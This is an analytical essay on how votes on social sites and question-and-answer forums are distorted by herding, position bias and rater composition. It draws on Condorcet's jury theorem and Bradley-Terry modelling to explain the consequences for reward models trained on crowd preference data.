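Displacement is easier to study where space is limited. A user sees only so many posts in a social media feed before they stop scrolling, so every post that the ranking moves up pushes another one down. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for users with the tweets those users would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by liking or replying.

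The algorithm showed users more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility toward the other political side than the chronological feed did. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen. People's reactions were therefore a poor guide to what they said they wanted, at least for politics.

This is better evidence of displacement than any we have for jokes, because the researchers could compare each user's feed with an alternative. But it doesn't show that voters prefer entertainment to substance. An algorithm chose the tweets by predicting reactions, and a reply may express disgust, whereas an upvote normally signals approval. The tweets it promoted were also angry rather than funny. Finally, users' stated wishes don't measure quality. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by those wishes,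 the feed became less angry and hostile, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

Singer and colleagues found that Reddit's votes shifted toward images, as the Fluff Principle predicts. This is the closest parallel from voting sites. But an image can have substance, such as a chart or a photograph of a rare bird, and a site-wide shift in votes toward images doesn't show that answers to questions ranked lower.

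### Popular choices and expert choices

Crowds and experts may prefer different work even when no jokes are involved. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CreativePreferences, a dataset of 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts. It covers seven fields, from mathematics and computer code to fiction and humor, and has 42 tasks in which a model must predict which texts people preferred.

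The tasks involve three types of judgment. Gatekeepers give verdicts, as when a conference accepts or rejects a paper. Experts select the best texts from a pool, as when a jury awards a prize. Communities vote, which Spangher and colleagues define broadly to include followers and academic citations as well as upvotes.

They mainly asked how much of each preference people can put into words. For each task, they built two models. One model's only inputs were how well a text met a list of written criteria, such as a clear argument or a steady rhythm, and how it did on simple automatic checks. The other could also learn directly from the full text. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

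For upvotes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, the full model scored 0.792 and the model with written criteria 0.665. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore:

(0.665 - 0.5) / (0.792 - 0.5) = 0.57

The other 43% is something that readers consistently reward but the researchers could not write down as criteria. They found no such gap for best-of lists compiled by experts in creative writing.

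Across 28 tasks, the median difference between the two models' scores was 0.047 for community votes, 0.044 for gatekeepers' verdicts and 0.022 for experts' selections of winners. Community votes were the hardest to explain in words, but only slightly harder than gatekeepers' verdicts. Experts' selections were easier to explain than either, by a wider margin.

A preference can be good even if it is hard to explain. Two annotators examined texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the written criteria. The qualities they noted most often were clear writing, a twist and novelty, none of which suggests fluff. The study measures how well people can explain a preference, but it doesn't test whether voters chose worse texts than experts did.

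The crowd and the experts also judged different texts in most of the tasks. For example, upvotes on jokes and prizes for academic papers differ in far more than who awarded them. Question-and-answer sites allow a closer comparison because the person who asked can accept an answer, someone can offer a reward (a bounty) for the best one, and other readers can vote. The table shows the share of predictable preference that the written criteria missed.

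| Site | Asker's accepted answer | Bounty winner | Readers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange | 8% | 10% | 26% |

On the mathematics site, the crowd's votes were much harder to explain than one person's choice, but this was not true on Stack Overflow, so we can't confidently attribute the gap on the mathematics site to the crowd.

Individual judges, like crowds, reward presentation. On the mathematics site, automatic checks meant to test whether an answer was correct barely helped predict which one the asker accepted, scoring 0.55 at most. Criteria such as a brief, clear argument with no missing steps scored 0.65 to 0.66. The correctness checks may have scored low because most of the answers were correct, and a simple program is also a poor judge of a proof written in prose.

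The dataset contains 2,202 academic papers with both expert selections and citation counts. The researchers ranked 171 properties of these papers by how well each predicted selection, and then by how well each predicted citations. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, so the qualities that predicted popularity and expert approval overlapped but clearly differed. This is the study's best evidence that the two kinds of judgment differ. But most people who cite academic papers are researchers themselves, so the comparison is largely between two groups of experts.

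The web fiction site Royal Road has all three types of judgment within one community. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria predicted editors' picks fairly well, while the full model predicted which stories gained followers better than the criteria did. They conclude that the type of judgment, not the type of text, produces the difference. The evidence is too thin to support this conclusion, because the sample had only 26 editors' picks, too few to train a full model for comparison, and the researchers warn that the result for followers may reflect a weakness in their measuring method.

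The dataset includes jokes, but they are compared only with other jokes, so their upvotes can't show whether voters would choose a joke over useful advice. Among the written predictors of upvotes in r/Jokes, the best were how shareable a joke seemed and how well it misled the reader before the punchline.

Upvotes can reflect a post's timing and position as well as the community's taste. For stories in r/WritingPrompts, time of posting and place in the thread predicted upvotes better than the full text did, with a score of 0.829 against 0.792. A developer who trains a reward model on those votes as judgments of writing would partly be training it to predict which stories were posted early.

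### Does displacement grow with participation?

Spangher and colleagues also report that the part of a preference that people can't put into words tends to be larger when more people judge, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that size itself changes what a group rewards.

The number of judges varies mainly because the tasks involve different types of judgment. One person accepts an answer, about four reviewers assess a paper, and hundreds of readers may upvote a story. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that the correlation largely repeats the difference between community votes and other judgments. The vote data are also circular, because the number of people who upvoted a story is both its number of judges and the measure of whether it was preferred. No one compared the judgments of ten people with those of a thousand similar people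 on the same texts. Even a sound correlation would concern how hard a preference is to explain, not whether voters prefer jokes to information.

Changes within a single forum are more relevant. Park and colleagues tracked how strongly communities favored humor between 2019 and 2023, again using predicted votes. In r/wallstreetbets, the preference for humor increased after the influx of new members during the GameStop episode in early 2021, which is the pattern that long-standing members of growing forums complain about.

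But some members who disliked the forum's culture also left. In 2021 they founded r/wallstreetbetsnew to discuss trading more seriously, and that forum became less humorous over time. Park and colleagues suggest that this departure may have changed the original community. Losing the serious members would raise the share of joke-lovers even if no newcomers had arrived. The increase could therefore have come from the newcomers, the departures or the excitement over the share price, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

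Voters' taste for humor can also fade, as it did in r/democrats and r/republican, where it rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. An outside event apparently caused the change, which later reversed, so it doesn't fit a steady shift toward jokes.

There is almost no direct evidence for or against the claim that jokes increasingly displace substance as participation grows. Lin and colleagues did not measure humor in the subreddits that became defaults. Researchers could test the claim directly by having people label comments from those subreddits, from before and after the influx of users, as jokes or substantive contributions, and then checking which kind ranked higher in the same threads.

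## How do position, visible scores and overload distort votes?

People can vote only on what they see, and on most voting sites earlier votes help decide which posts people see. A post's score therefore depends partly on its luck in the first minutes or hours. This is a problem for anyone who reuses scores as preference data, because two replies can end up with very different scores even if readers would have liked them equally.

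### From an early vote to a high score

In 2014, subreddits ranked posts by a "hot score". Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula, in which the logarithm is to base 10:

hot score = log(upvotes - downvotes) - age in minutes / 750

A post with a score of 10 ranks level with a post that has a score of 1 and is 750 minutes (12.5 hours) newer. Because the ranking uses the logarithm of the score, early votes count the most. Going from a score of 1 to 2 helps a post as much as being 226 minutes newer, while going from 100 to 101 helps only as much as being about three minutes newer.

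Suppose two equally good posts arrive at the same time, and the first reader happens to see only one and upvotes it. That post moves above the other, so more people see it and some upvote it, which keeps it high on the page as it ages. The other post may drop out of sight before anyone judges it. Their final scores differ greatly, although no voter compared the two and preferred one.

The way a page displays items may also affect how readers vote. Researchers call it herding when the votes people can see influence their own, and position bias when people choose an item because of its place in the list.

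Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), measured this loop in both directions on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. They recorded the feed every two minutes for 11 months and compared similar posts from a sample of 10,000. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up in the next two minutes. Moving up at least one place then raised the rate of new comments by 8%, and moving up five or more raised it by 10%. These figures are for comments rather than votes, and matching similar posts is less reliable than assigning places at random.

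### Randomly assigned votes

A comment with many early upvotes may simply be good, so researchers who want to measure herding need votes unrelated to quality. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor created such votes on a news site similar to Reddit. For five months they randomly gave some new comments an upvote, gave others a downvote, and left the rest alone. Of the 101,281 comments in the experiment, 4,049 received the upvote and 1,942 the downvote, according to a newspaper report republished by Observatório da Imprensa.

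MIT News reports that the next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had an artificial upvote. Comments with an artificial upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average than untreated ones, and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. The artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also attracted upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct them, and final scores were about the same as those of untreated comments. Mistaken early downvotes on such a site therefore don't offset the lasting increase in scores from mistaken early upvotes.

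A higher score could mean that readers changed their opinions or that more of the comment's natural supporters voted. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the treatment brought in more votes, with little sign that it attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

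The herding also depended on the topic. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology, general news or "fun". The researchers could not explain this pattern.

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, described in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Posts given a random upvote finished 11% higher than the control group, and posts given a random downvote finished 5.2% lower, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. To the researchers' surprise, delaying the vote generally made no difference. If the upvote had worked mainly by lifting new posts in the ranking, a delayed upvote should have had a much smaller effect.

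### Parallel music markets

A site has only one history, so nobody can tell whether its most popular post would come out on top again if the site started over. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), addressed this problem by running several copies of a music site at once. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

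The researchers treated a song's share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts as a measure of its quality. They ran two experiments. In one, the site showed the counts but arranged the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the other, it listed the songs in a single column from most to least downloaded.

In both experiments, visible counts gave the most popular songs a larger share of downloads and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects were stronger when the site also sorted the songs. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

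The random grid clearly shows that visible counts can sway people even when position plays no part, but sorting seems to be what makes an early lead last. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the original data to compare how well a song's quality and the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted its later popularity. The early choices were the better predictor when the site sorted the songs, while quality was better when the site showed them in random order with their counts. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports from its own experiment that social influence need not make outcomes unpredictable.

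In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered. Hashemi and colleagues describe a later reanalysis of the 2006 data, which found that downloads matched quality more closely as people made more choices.

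Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models, which read lyrics instead of hearing songs. Visible counts shifted the models' recommendations from their independent choices about nine times as much as they had shifted people's, or four times as much when the list was also sorted. More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 was close to human susceptibility when the list was sorted. Replacing human raters with models would therefore not remove herding if the models could see one another's verdicts.

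### Longer lists of answers

Stack Exchange lists the highest-scoring answers first by default, and a voter with eight answers to read may not reach the last ones. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) examined 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. The researchers reconstructed each thread as it stood just before a vote and used 12 properties of the answers, such as readability and the writer's reputation, to predict which answer the voter would choose.

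An answer's position on the page and its share of the thread's words were the strongest predictors of votes. Both became more important as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. Voters tended to choose answers that took up more of the page than the others, although word count itself had a slightly negative association with votes.

Voters were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it, and this difference also grew with the number of answers. Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, so there is reason to be cautious about treating the accepted answer as the best one, as much earlier research did.

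Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people who face too many answers take shortcuts. They acknowledge that people who vote late, when threads are already long, may instead just be "lazier" than those who vote early. They also couldn't fully separate voting by position from voting by quality, since good answers usually rise to the top. They argue that if an answer's position were only a sign of its quality, voters would not rely on it more in longer threads. But longer threads have often collected more votes, so their order may be a better guide to quality, and voters may be right to rely on it more.

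### Equal scores in different places

A change on Stack Overflow allowed a better test. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with the same score from oldest to newest. After that, it listed them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) examined votes for one of two tied answers before and after the change. Because the answers were tied, voters had no reason to prefer either one based on its displayed score.

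The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. This understates the effect of position, because a random order still puts the older answer first half the time. In threads with about 15 answers, the older one received about 45% of the pair's votes when it came first and about 35% in random order. It must therefore have received about 25% when it came second:

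(0.45 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.35

Moving up one place nearly doubled the older answer's share of the votes, but it still received fewer votes than the newer answer.

The same researchers also ran trials on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, using questions and answers from a Stack Exchange forum for people learning English. They analyzed choices by 498 workers, who were each paid $0.50 to choose "the most correct answer" to ten questions, with either two or eight answers per question. Some workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw them sorted by score and believed that the scores counted earlier workers' choices, but the researchers had generated the scores at random.

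When workers saw two answers without scores, they chose the second more often, which the researchers could not explain. When the two answers had scores, workers chose the top one 58% of the time. When they saw eight answers with scores, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time, although the answers had been placed at random. Workers who saw scores also moved their mouse over the lower answers less often, which suggests that they gave those answers less attention.

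In the two-answer trials, each position received almost the same share of votes as on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites, where the order depends on real votes. Burghardt and colleagues infer that position matters more than quality in most threads, which have few answers. But the shares could also match if Stack Exchange's top answers get more votes because they are better. With eight answers, Stack Exchange voters favored the top one more strongly than the workers did, as we would expect if it was often the best.

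The workers also responded to quality. When the researchers averaged over positions, largely the same answers were popular whether workers saw two answers or eight. A site could therefore find good answers by showing each early voter the answers in a different order, without scores.

### Do displayed scores matter on their own?

In the Mechanical Turk trials, an answer's score had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for its position. This result need not conflict with the herding that Muchnik and colleagues found, because the two studies examined different questions.

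The Mechanical Turk page always put the highest score first, so the effect of a score's size could be tested only by comparing answers in the same position, such as a top answer with 24 points and a top answer with 15. The exact score made no clear difference, but workers chose answers at the top of the list more often when scores were displayed. They may have trusted the order more when they thought other people had produced it. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not fully separate score from position, but they say early results from trials that did also showed a minimal effect.

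In the news-site experiment, one extra point made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote. Greater exposure can't explain that figure, because it covers only people who viewed the comment. In the music experiment with the random grid, visible counts also had an effect without sorting. Displayed scores can therefore influence people's choices on their own, at least in some settings.

Differences in the task may explain why the effect was so weak among the Mechanical Turk workers. They had to choose one answer to get paid, whereas a reader of a news site can scroll past a comment without voting, so a visible upvote may be enough to prompt another. The subject may also matter, because a question about English usage often has a correct answer, while a political comment invites agreement or disagreement. But herding was also absent from the "fun" section of the news site, so the difference can't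 be only between fact and opinion. The workers also made fewer than 1,700 choices among eight answers with scores, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) analyzed Stack Exchange voting logs using instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on differences in votes or position unrelated to an answer's quality. Compared with this method, ordinary regression overstated the influence of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated position bias by a factor of up to 1.9. On question-and-answer sites, early votes therefore probably do influence later ones, but less than they appear to, and the order of the answers is the larger problem.

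### Good posts that nobody noticed

Many posts never get the early vote that would start them rising. In a 2013 study of r/pics, Eric Gilbert found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them, and noticed them only when someone posted them again.

A low score can therefore mean that few people saw a post, rather than that they disliked it. Gilbert's figure covers only links that eventually succeeded, not those that failed and were never resubmitted, so it does not show that Reddit loses half of its good links. The later submission may also have had a better title or come at a better time. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) summarizes a study of resubmitted images, which found that the title and the choice of subreddit affected a picture's success, as did the picture itself.

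The posts that do get attention are ranked more sensibly than these results might suggest. Stoddard collected votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, from Hacker News and five large subreddits. He defined an article's quality as the score it would have received if the site had listed articles in random order and hidden their scores. Nobody could observe that score, so he estimated it with a model:

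expected votes = exp(quality + position effect + a × age + b × log(score))

The model estimates how many votes each position usually brings, and gives an article a higher quality estimate if it gets more votes than its position, age and current score would predict. Stoddard tested the model on the music experiment, using downloads in the group that saw no download counts as the benchmark for quality. The model explained 80% of the variation in those downloads.

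The correlation between articles' estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News (1 would mean identical rankings). Mediocre articles seldom became the most popular, but articles of similar quality could differ widely in popularity.

These correlations leave out the articles that dropped from view too soon to measure. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 appeared in its main ranking. Stoddard suggests that many articles first disappear regardless of quality, and that the rest are then ranked fairly well by quality.

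His measure may also overstate how well Reddit's votes reflect quality. The model allows a visible score to change how many people vote, but it estimates quality from the observed balance of upvotes and downvotes. If a high score leads readers to vote up instead of down, that herding raises the estimate. And since quality here means popularity under fair conditions, the measure still favors posts that are easy to judge, as in Graham's Fluff Principle.

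Later methods try to correct more of these errors. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) aims to remove both position bias and herding at once, since correcting only one leaves the other in the estimate.

### More voters or more items

Growth usually brings both more voters and more things to vote on, and these have opposite effects on how much attention each item gets. Suppose 1,000 people each judge ten posts a day on a site that receives 500 new posts:

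| Change | Judgments per day | New posts per day | Judgments per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Twice as many voters | 20,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Twice as many posts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Twice as many of both | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

Reddit's history resembles the last row. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, found that about 52% of posts from August 2014 had received no votes or mostly downvotes. The share had been about 75% between 2008 and 2010, then fell to around half and stayed there while the site kept growing. Olson concludes that new users' extra posts offset their extra votes. This average may hide an uneven distribution, since Lin and colleagues found that activity was concentrated on a smaller share of posts in busier months.

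Burghardt and colleagues found that reliance on position rose with the number of answers to a question, which is separate from the number of users on the site. Dev and colleagues found fewer answers per question as the number of users grew on most Stack Exchange sites, so growth did not necessarily make the typical thread harder to judge.

For a fixed number of items, more voters reduce random error but don't necessarily remove the influence of visible scores. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) models sites that display an average rating. In the model, each person gives a rating between their own opinion and the average they see. If the people who like an item are swayed as easily as those who dislike it, early mistakes fade and the average approaches the true mean.

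The average can stay wrong if one side is easier to sway. Suppose half of the raters would give an item 1 and ignore the displayed average, while the other half would give it 0 but move halfway toward the average they see. Their independent opinions have a mean of 0.5. The displayed average, x, settles where new ratings on average equal it:

x = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5x

The solution is x = 0.67, however many people rate the item. The model also allows for raters who give less weight to an average that is far from their own opinion. In that case, the average rating from a sharply divided population can settle at either of two values, and the first few ratings may determine which.

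## When does adding raters correct an error, and when does it entrench it?

Adding raters cancels out random mistakes, but not a lean toward the wrong answer that most of them share. If they do share one, a large pool might judge worse than a small one, even on a site that hides its scores and shuffles its answers so that every rater judges alone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version of his result. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, and that probability is above one half. The votes are independent, so one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right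 rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

The same reasoning works in reverse when p is below one half. Each additional pair of voters makes the majority less reliable, and the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong.

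The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and a question of taste may not have one. It therefore applies to preference data only when developers want raters to match the facts or the designers' own judgment, not when they want to learn what a pool likes.

### A pool of careful and casual raters

Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a witty one that doesn't help, and the developer wants the accurate one. Careful raters choose it 80% of the time and casual raters 30% of the time. If c is the share of careful raters in the pool, the probability that a randomly drawn rater chooses the accurate answer is:

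p = 0.8 × c + 0.3 × (1 - c)

The value of p is 0.60 when 60% of raters are careful and 0.45 when 30% are. The table shows how often the majority picks the accurate answer if each rater is drawn at random from the pool.

| Number of raters | 60% careful | 30% careful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Suppose a forum grew from 11 voters to 101 while its share of careful voters fell from 60% to 30%. The majority's accuracy would fall from 75% to 16%, even though the number of careful voters would rise from about seven to about 30. With the original mix, the same growth would have raised accuracy to 98%. Adding voters lowered accuracy only because the change in composition had pushed p below one half.

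The break-even point is p = 0.5, which occurs when 40% of the raters are careful. Adding raters in the same proportions helps above that share and hurts below it. The threshold depends on how often casual raters choose the accurate answer. If they chose it 45% of the time instead of 30%, the threshold would fall to one careful rater in seven.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fits the score gap that best matches each answer's share of the votes, rather than just picking the majority's choice. If p is the accurate answer's share, its lead is the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p). That lead would be +0.41 in the pool with 60% careful raters, -0.20 in the pool with 30%, and +1.39 with careful raters alone.

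Collecting more data from the same pool would make the estimates of these gaps more precise but would not change the gaps themselves. With 101 choices from the pool with 30% careful raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.59 to +0.19, so a developer could see that the result was uncertain. With 10,000 choices, it runs from -0.24 to -0.16, and the developer might mistake that precision for evidence that the witty answer is better.

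### Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters can violate Condorcet's independence assumption without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who rely on the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking tend to be right or wrong together. An ambiguous line in the written instructions could likewise lead paid annotators to make the same mistake. On voting sites, herding also makes errors more correlated.

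This correlation reduces the useful size of a pool. Count each correct vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. With n independent raters, the share of correct votes has a variance (a measure of how much it would fluctuate if we repeated the poll) of p(1 - p)/n. If the votes of every two raters have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always match, the variance becomes:

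variance = p(1 - p)/n × (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

We can then ask how many independent votes would fluctuate by the same amount:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

When the correlation between votes (ρ) is 0.1, 101 votes are equivalent to 101/11, or about 9, independent votes. The majority would be right only about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if all 101 votes were independent. Recruiting more people barely helps, since 1,000 votes are equivalent to 9.9 independent votes, and the limit for any number of votes is 1/ρ, or 10.

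A shared lean is a different problem because it changes p. In the pool with 30% careful raters, the same correlation would raise the majority's chance of being right from 16% to about 38%, because the majority vote would vary more and so land on the right answer more often despite the raters' lean toward the wrong one. Reducing the correlation between raters therefore helps only if they lean toward the right answer.

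Raters may also lean toward the right answer on some comparisons and the wrong answer on others. Suppose half of all comparisons are easy, and each rater gets them right 80% of the time. The other half are misleading, and each rater gets them right 45% of the time. A single rater is right on 62.5% of comparisons. A majority vote of nine raters is right on 68%, but a majority vote of 101 is right on only 58%, because it gets almost all the easy ones right and most of the misleading ones wrong. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls toward 50%. Adding raters eventually makes the verdicts worse in this example, even though the group's makeup stays the same and the average rater does better than chance.

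*Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos) uses simulations and mathematical analysis to show that a moderate group size is often best when tasks vary in difficulty. Galesic's institution, the Santa Fe Institute, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly selected people for decisions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

The group of nine does better on misleading comparisons only because chance sometimes overturns the raters' lean. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons at once, so those chance corrections average out and the lean remains. The group's better results therefore don't show that reward models need small pools.

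Changing the question can sometimes remove a bias that adding people would not. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, a season-long experiment published in 2011, football fans bet over $20,000 on professional games. A bet on the favorite paid off only if the team won by more than a set margin, called the point spread, and the researchers used spreads that put favorites at a disadvantage. The crowd chose favorites too often, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage, and the bias grew during the season. When the crowd instead estimated the point difference between the teams, its predictions were unbiased. Asking raters which answer is more accurate, instead of which is better, might help in the same way, but an experiment on football can't establish that.

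### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that most raters chose, but with three or more, it may not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another one, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

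Suppose 100 raters have these rankings of three answers:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |

A majority of 60 prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C, so A would win any vote between two answers. B loses to A but beats C by 90 to 10. The Borda counts are:

A: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60

B: (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65

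C: (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25

The reward model therefore ranks B first. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these votes put B about 0.15 above A, so the model predicts that 54% of raters would choose B over A, although only 40% do. The model gives each answer a single score, and B's score reflects its huge win over C as well as its loss to A. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41. The ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included.

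B may not be a bad choice, since 40 raters put A last and nobody put B last. Whether it is the better choice depends on how strongly each rater prefers one to the other, which comparisons don't record. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of this example, A is worth 10 points to the 60 raters who like it and nothing to the rest, while B is worth 3 points to most raters and 1 to a few. A's average value is 6 and B's is 2.8, so the reward model is wrong to rank B higher. But the same votes could come from raters who only slightly prefer A to B. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

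A hypothetical chatbot that advises college applicants illustrates the danger. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on its customers' feedback, it learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for most users, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

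This reversal comes from groups of raters who consistently want different things, and it persists as the pool grows. Random error doesn't cause it. If raters' judgments vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next, the learned order generally matches the order of average values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when data combine two criteria. They used Bai and colleagues' comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model might have guessed the criterion from the type of prompt, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 rejudge a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

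| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, then judged each answer by the low end of its range. The range tended to be wide where the two criteria conflicted, so helpful but harmful answers got lower scores. This lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points. Disagreement in a mixed pool can therefore be useful even if nobody recorded which criterion each rater applied. But the fix worked partly because the researchers knew they wanted to avoid harm. A developer can see from a wide range of scores that raters disagree,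 but can't tell from it which raters to follow.

### Small crowds of good judges

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. Duke professor Jack Soll asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-liter water bottle. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, one randomly chosen person's guess is off by $45 on average. The average of two people's guesses is off by $35, and the average of three by $30. Soll says going from 10 people to 50 improves accuracy only as much as going from one to two.

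If a large crowd adds so little, a small group of better judges may beat it. Soll, Albert Mannes and Richard Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), partly with economists' forecasts of figures such as inflation and unemployment. Larger groups of randomly chosen economists were always more accurate. But when the researchers ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average forecast of the top ten was more accurate than the whole panel's, and adding lower-ranked economists made it worse.

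*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Soll, 2013), an earlier talk on this research, reported an analysis of 90 datasets from economic forecasting and psychology experiments. It recommended ranking judges by recent performance and averaging the estimates of the top five. This method did well in a wide range of conditions, whereas averaging everyone or following the single best judge did well only in some. Five judges can still correct one another's errors, and the method doesn't require identifying the very best judge.

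*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) tried selection on a much larger scale, using an online fantasy soccer game. Managers in the game pick teams of real players and earn points when those players do well in matches. Each week, a manager names one player as captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers treated this choice as a vote and added up the points that each week's most popular captain earned over the 2012-13 season.

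They had past results for 61,635 managers from a random sample and ranked the managers using only their years of experience and their performance in earlier seasons.

| Whose choice of captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager picked at random | 212 on average |
| The most popular choice of all 61,635 managers | About 280 |
| The most popular choice of the top-ranked managers, for any group of up to 10,000 | Over 300 |

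About 30 randomly chosen managers did as well as all 61,635. Keeping only the top-ranked managers added at least 20 points, even though the ranking method explained only about a fifth of the variation in managers' scores. Averaging still mattered within the selected group, since 93% of the top 10,000 managers scored no more than 300 with their own captains. These results come from one season, and managers could choose a captain only from their own team, so some may have preferred a player they didn't have.

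Goldstein and colleagues use a simple model to explain why more voters can hurt even if every one of them is better than a coin flip. The best manager chooses the better of two players 80% of the time, and each manager after that is slightly worse. For the manager ranked m:

p = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98^(m - 1)

The 60th manager is right about 59% of the time, and those far down the list are barely better than chance. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers. After that, each new manager adds almost as much randomness to the vote as a coin flip would, but very little information. With 10,000 managers, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half by only 15, while chance typically shifts the total by about 50, so the majority is right about 62% of the time, less often than the best manager alone.

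Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter is equally good, so it doesn't rule out newcomers making the majority verdict less accurate. In the example with careful and casual raters, the casual ones lean toward the wrong answer. Nobody in the soccer model does, but the newcomers are so poorly informed that they still make the verdict less accurate.

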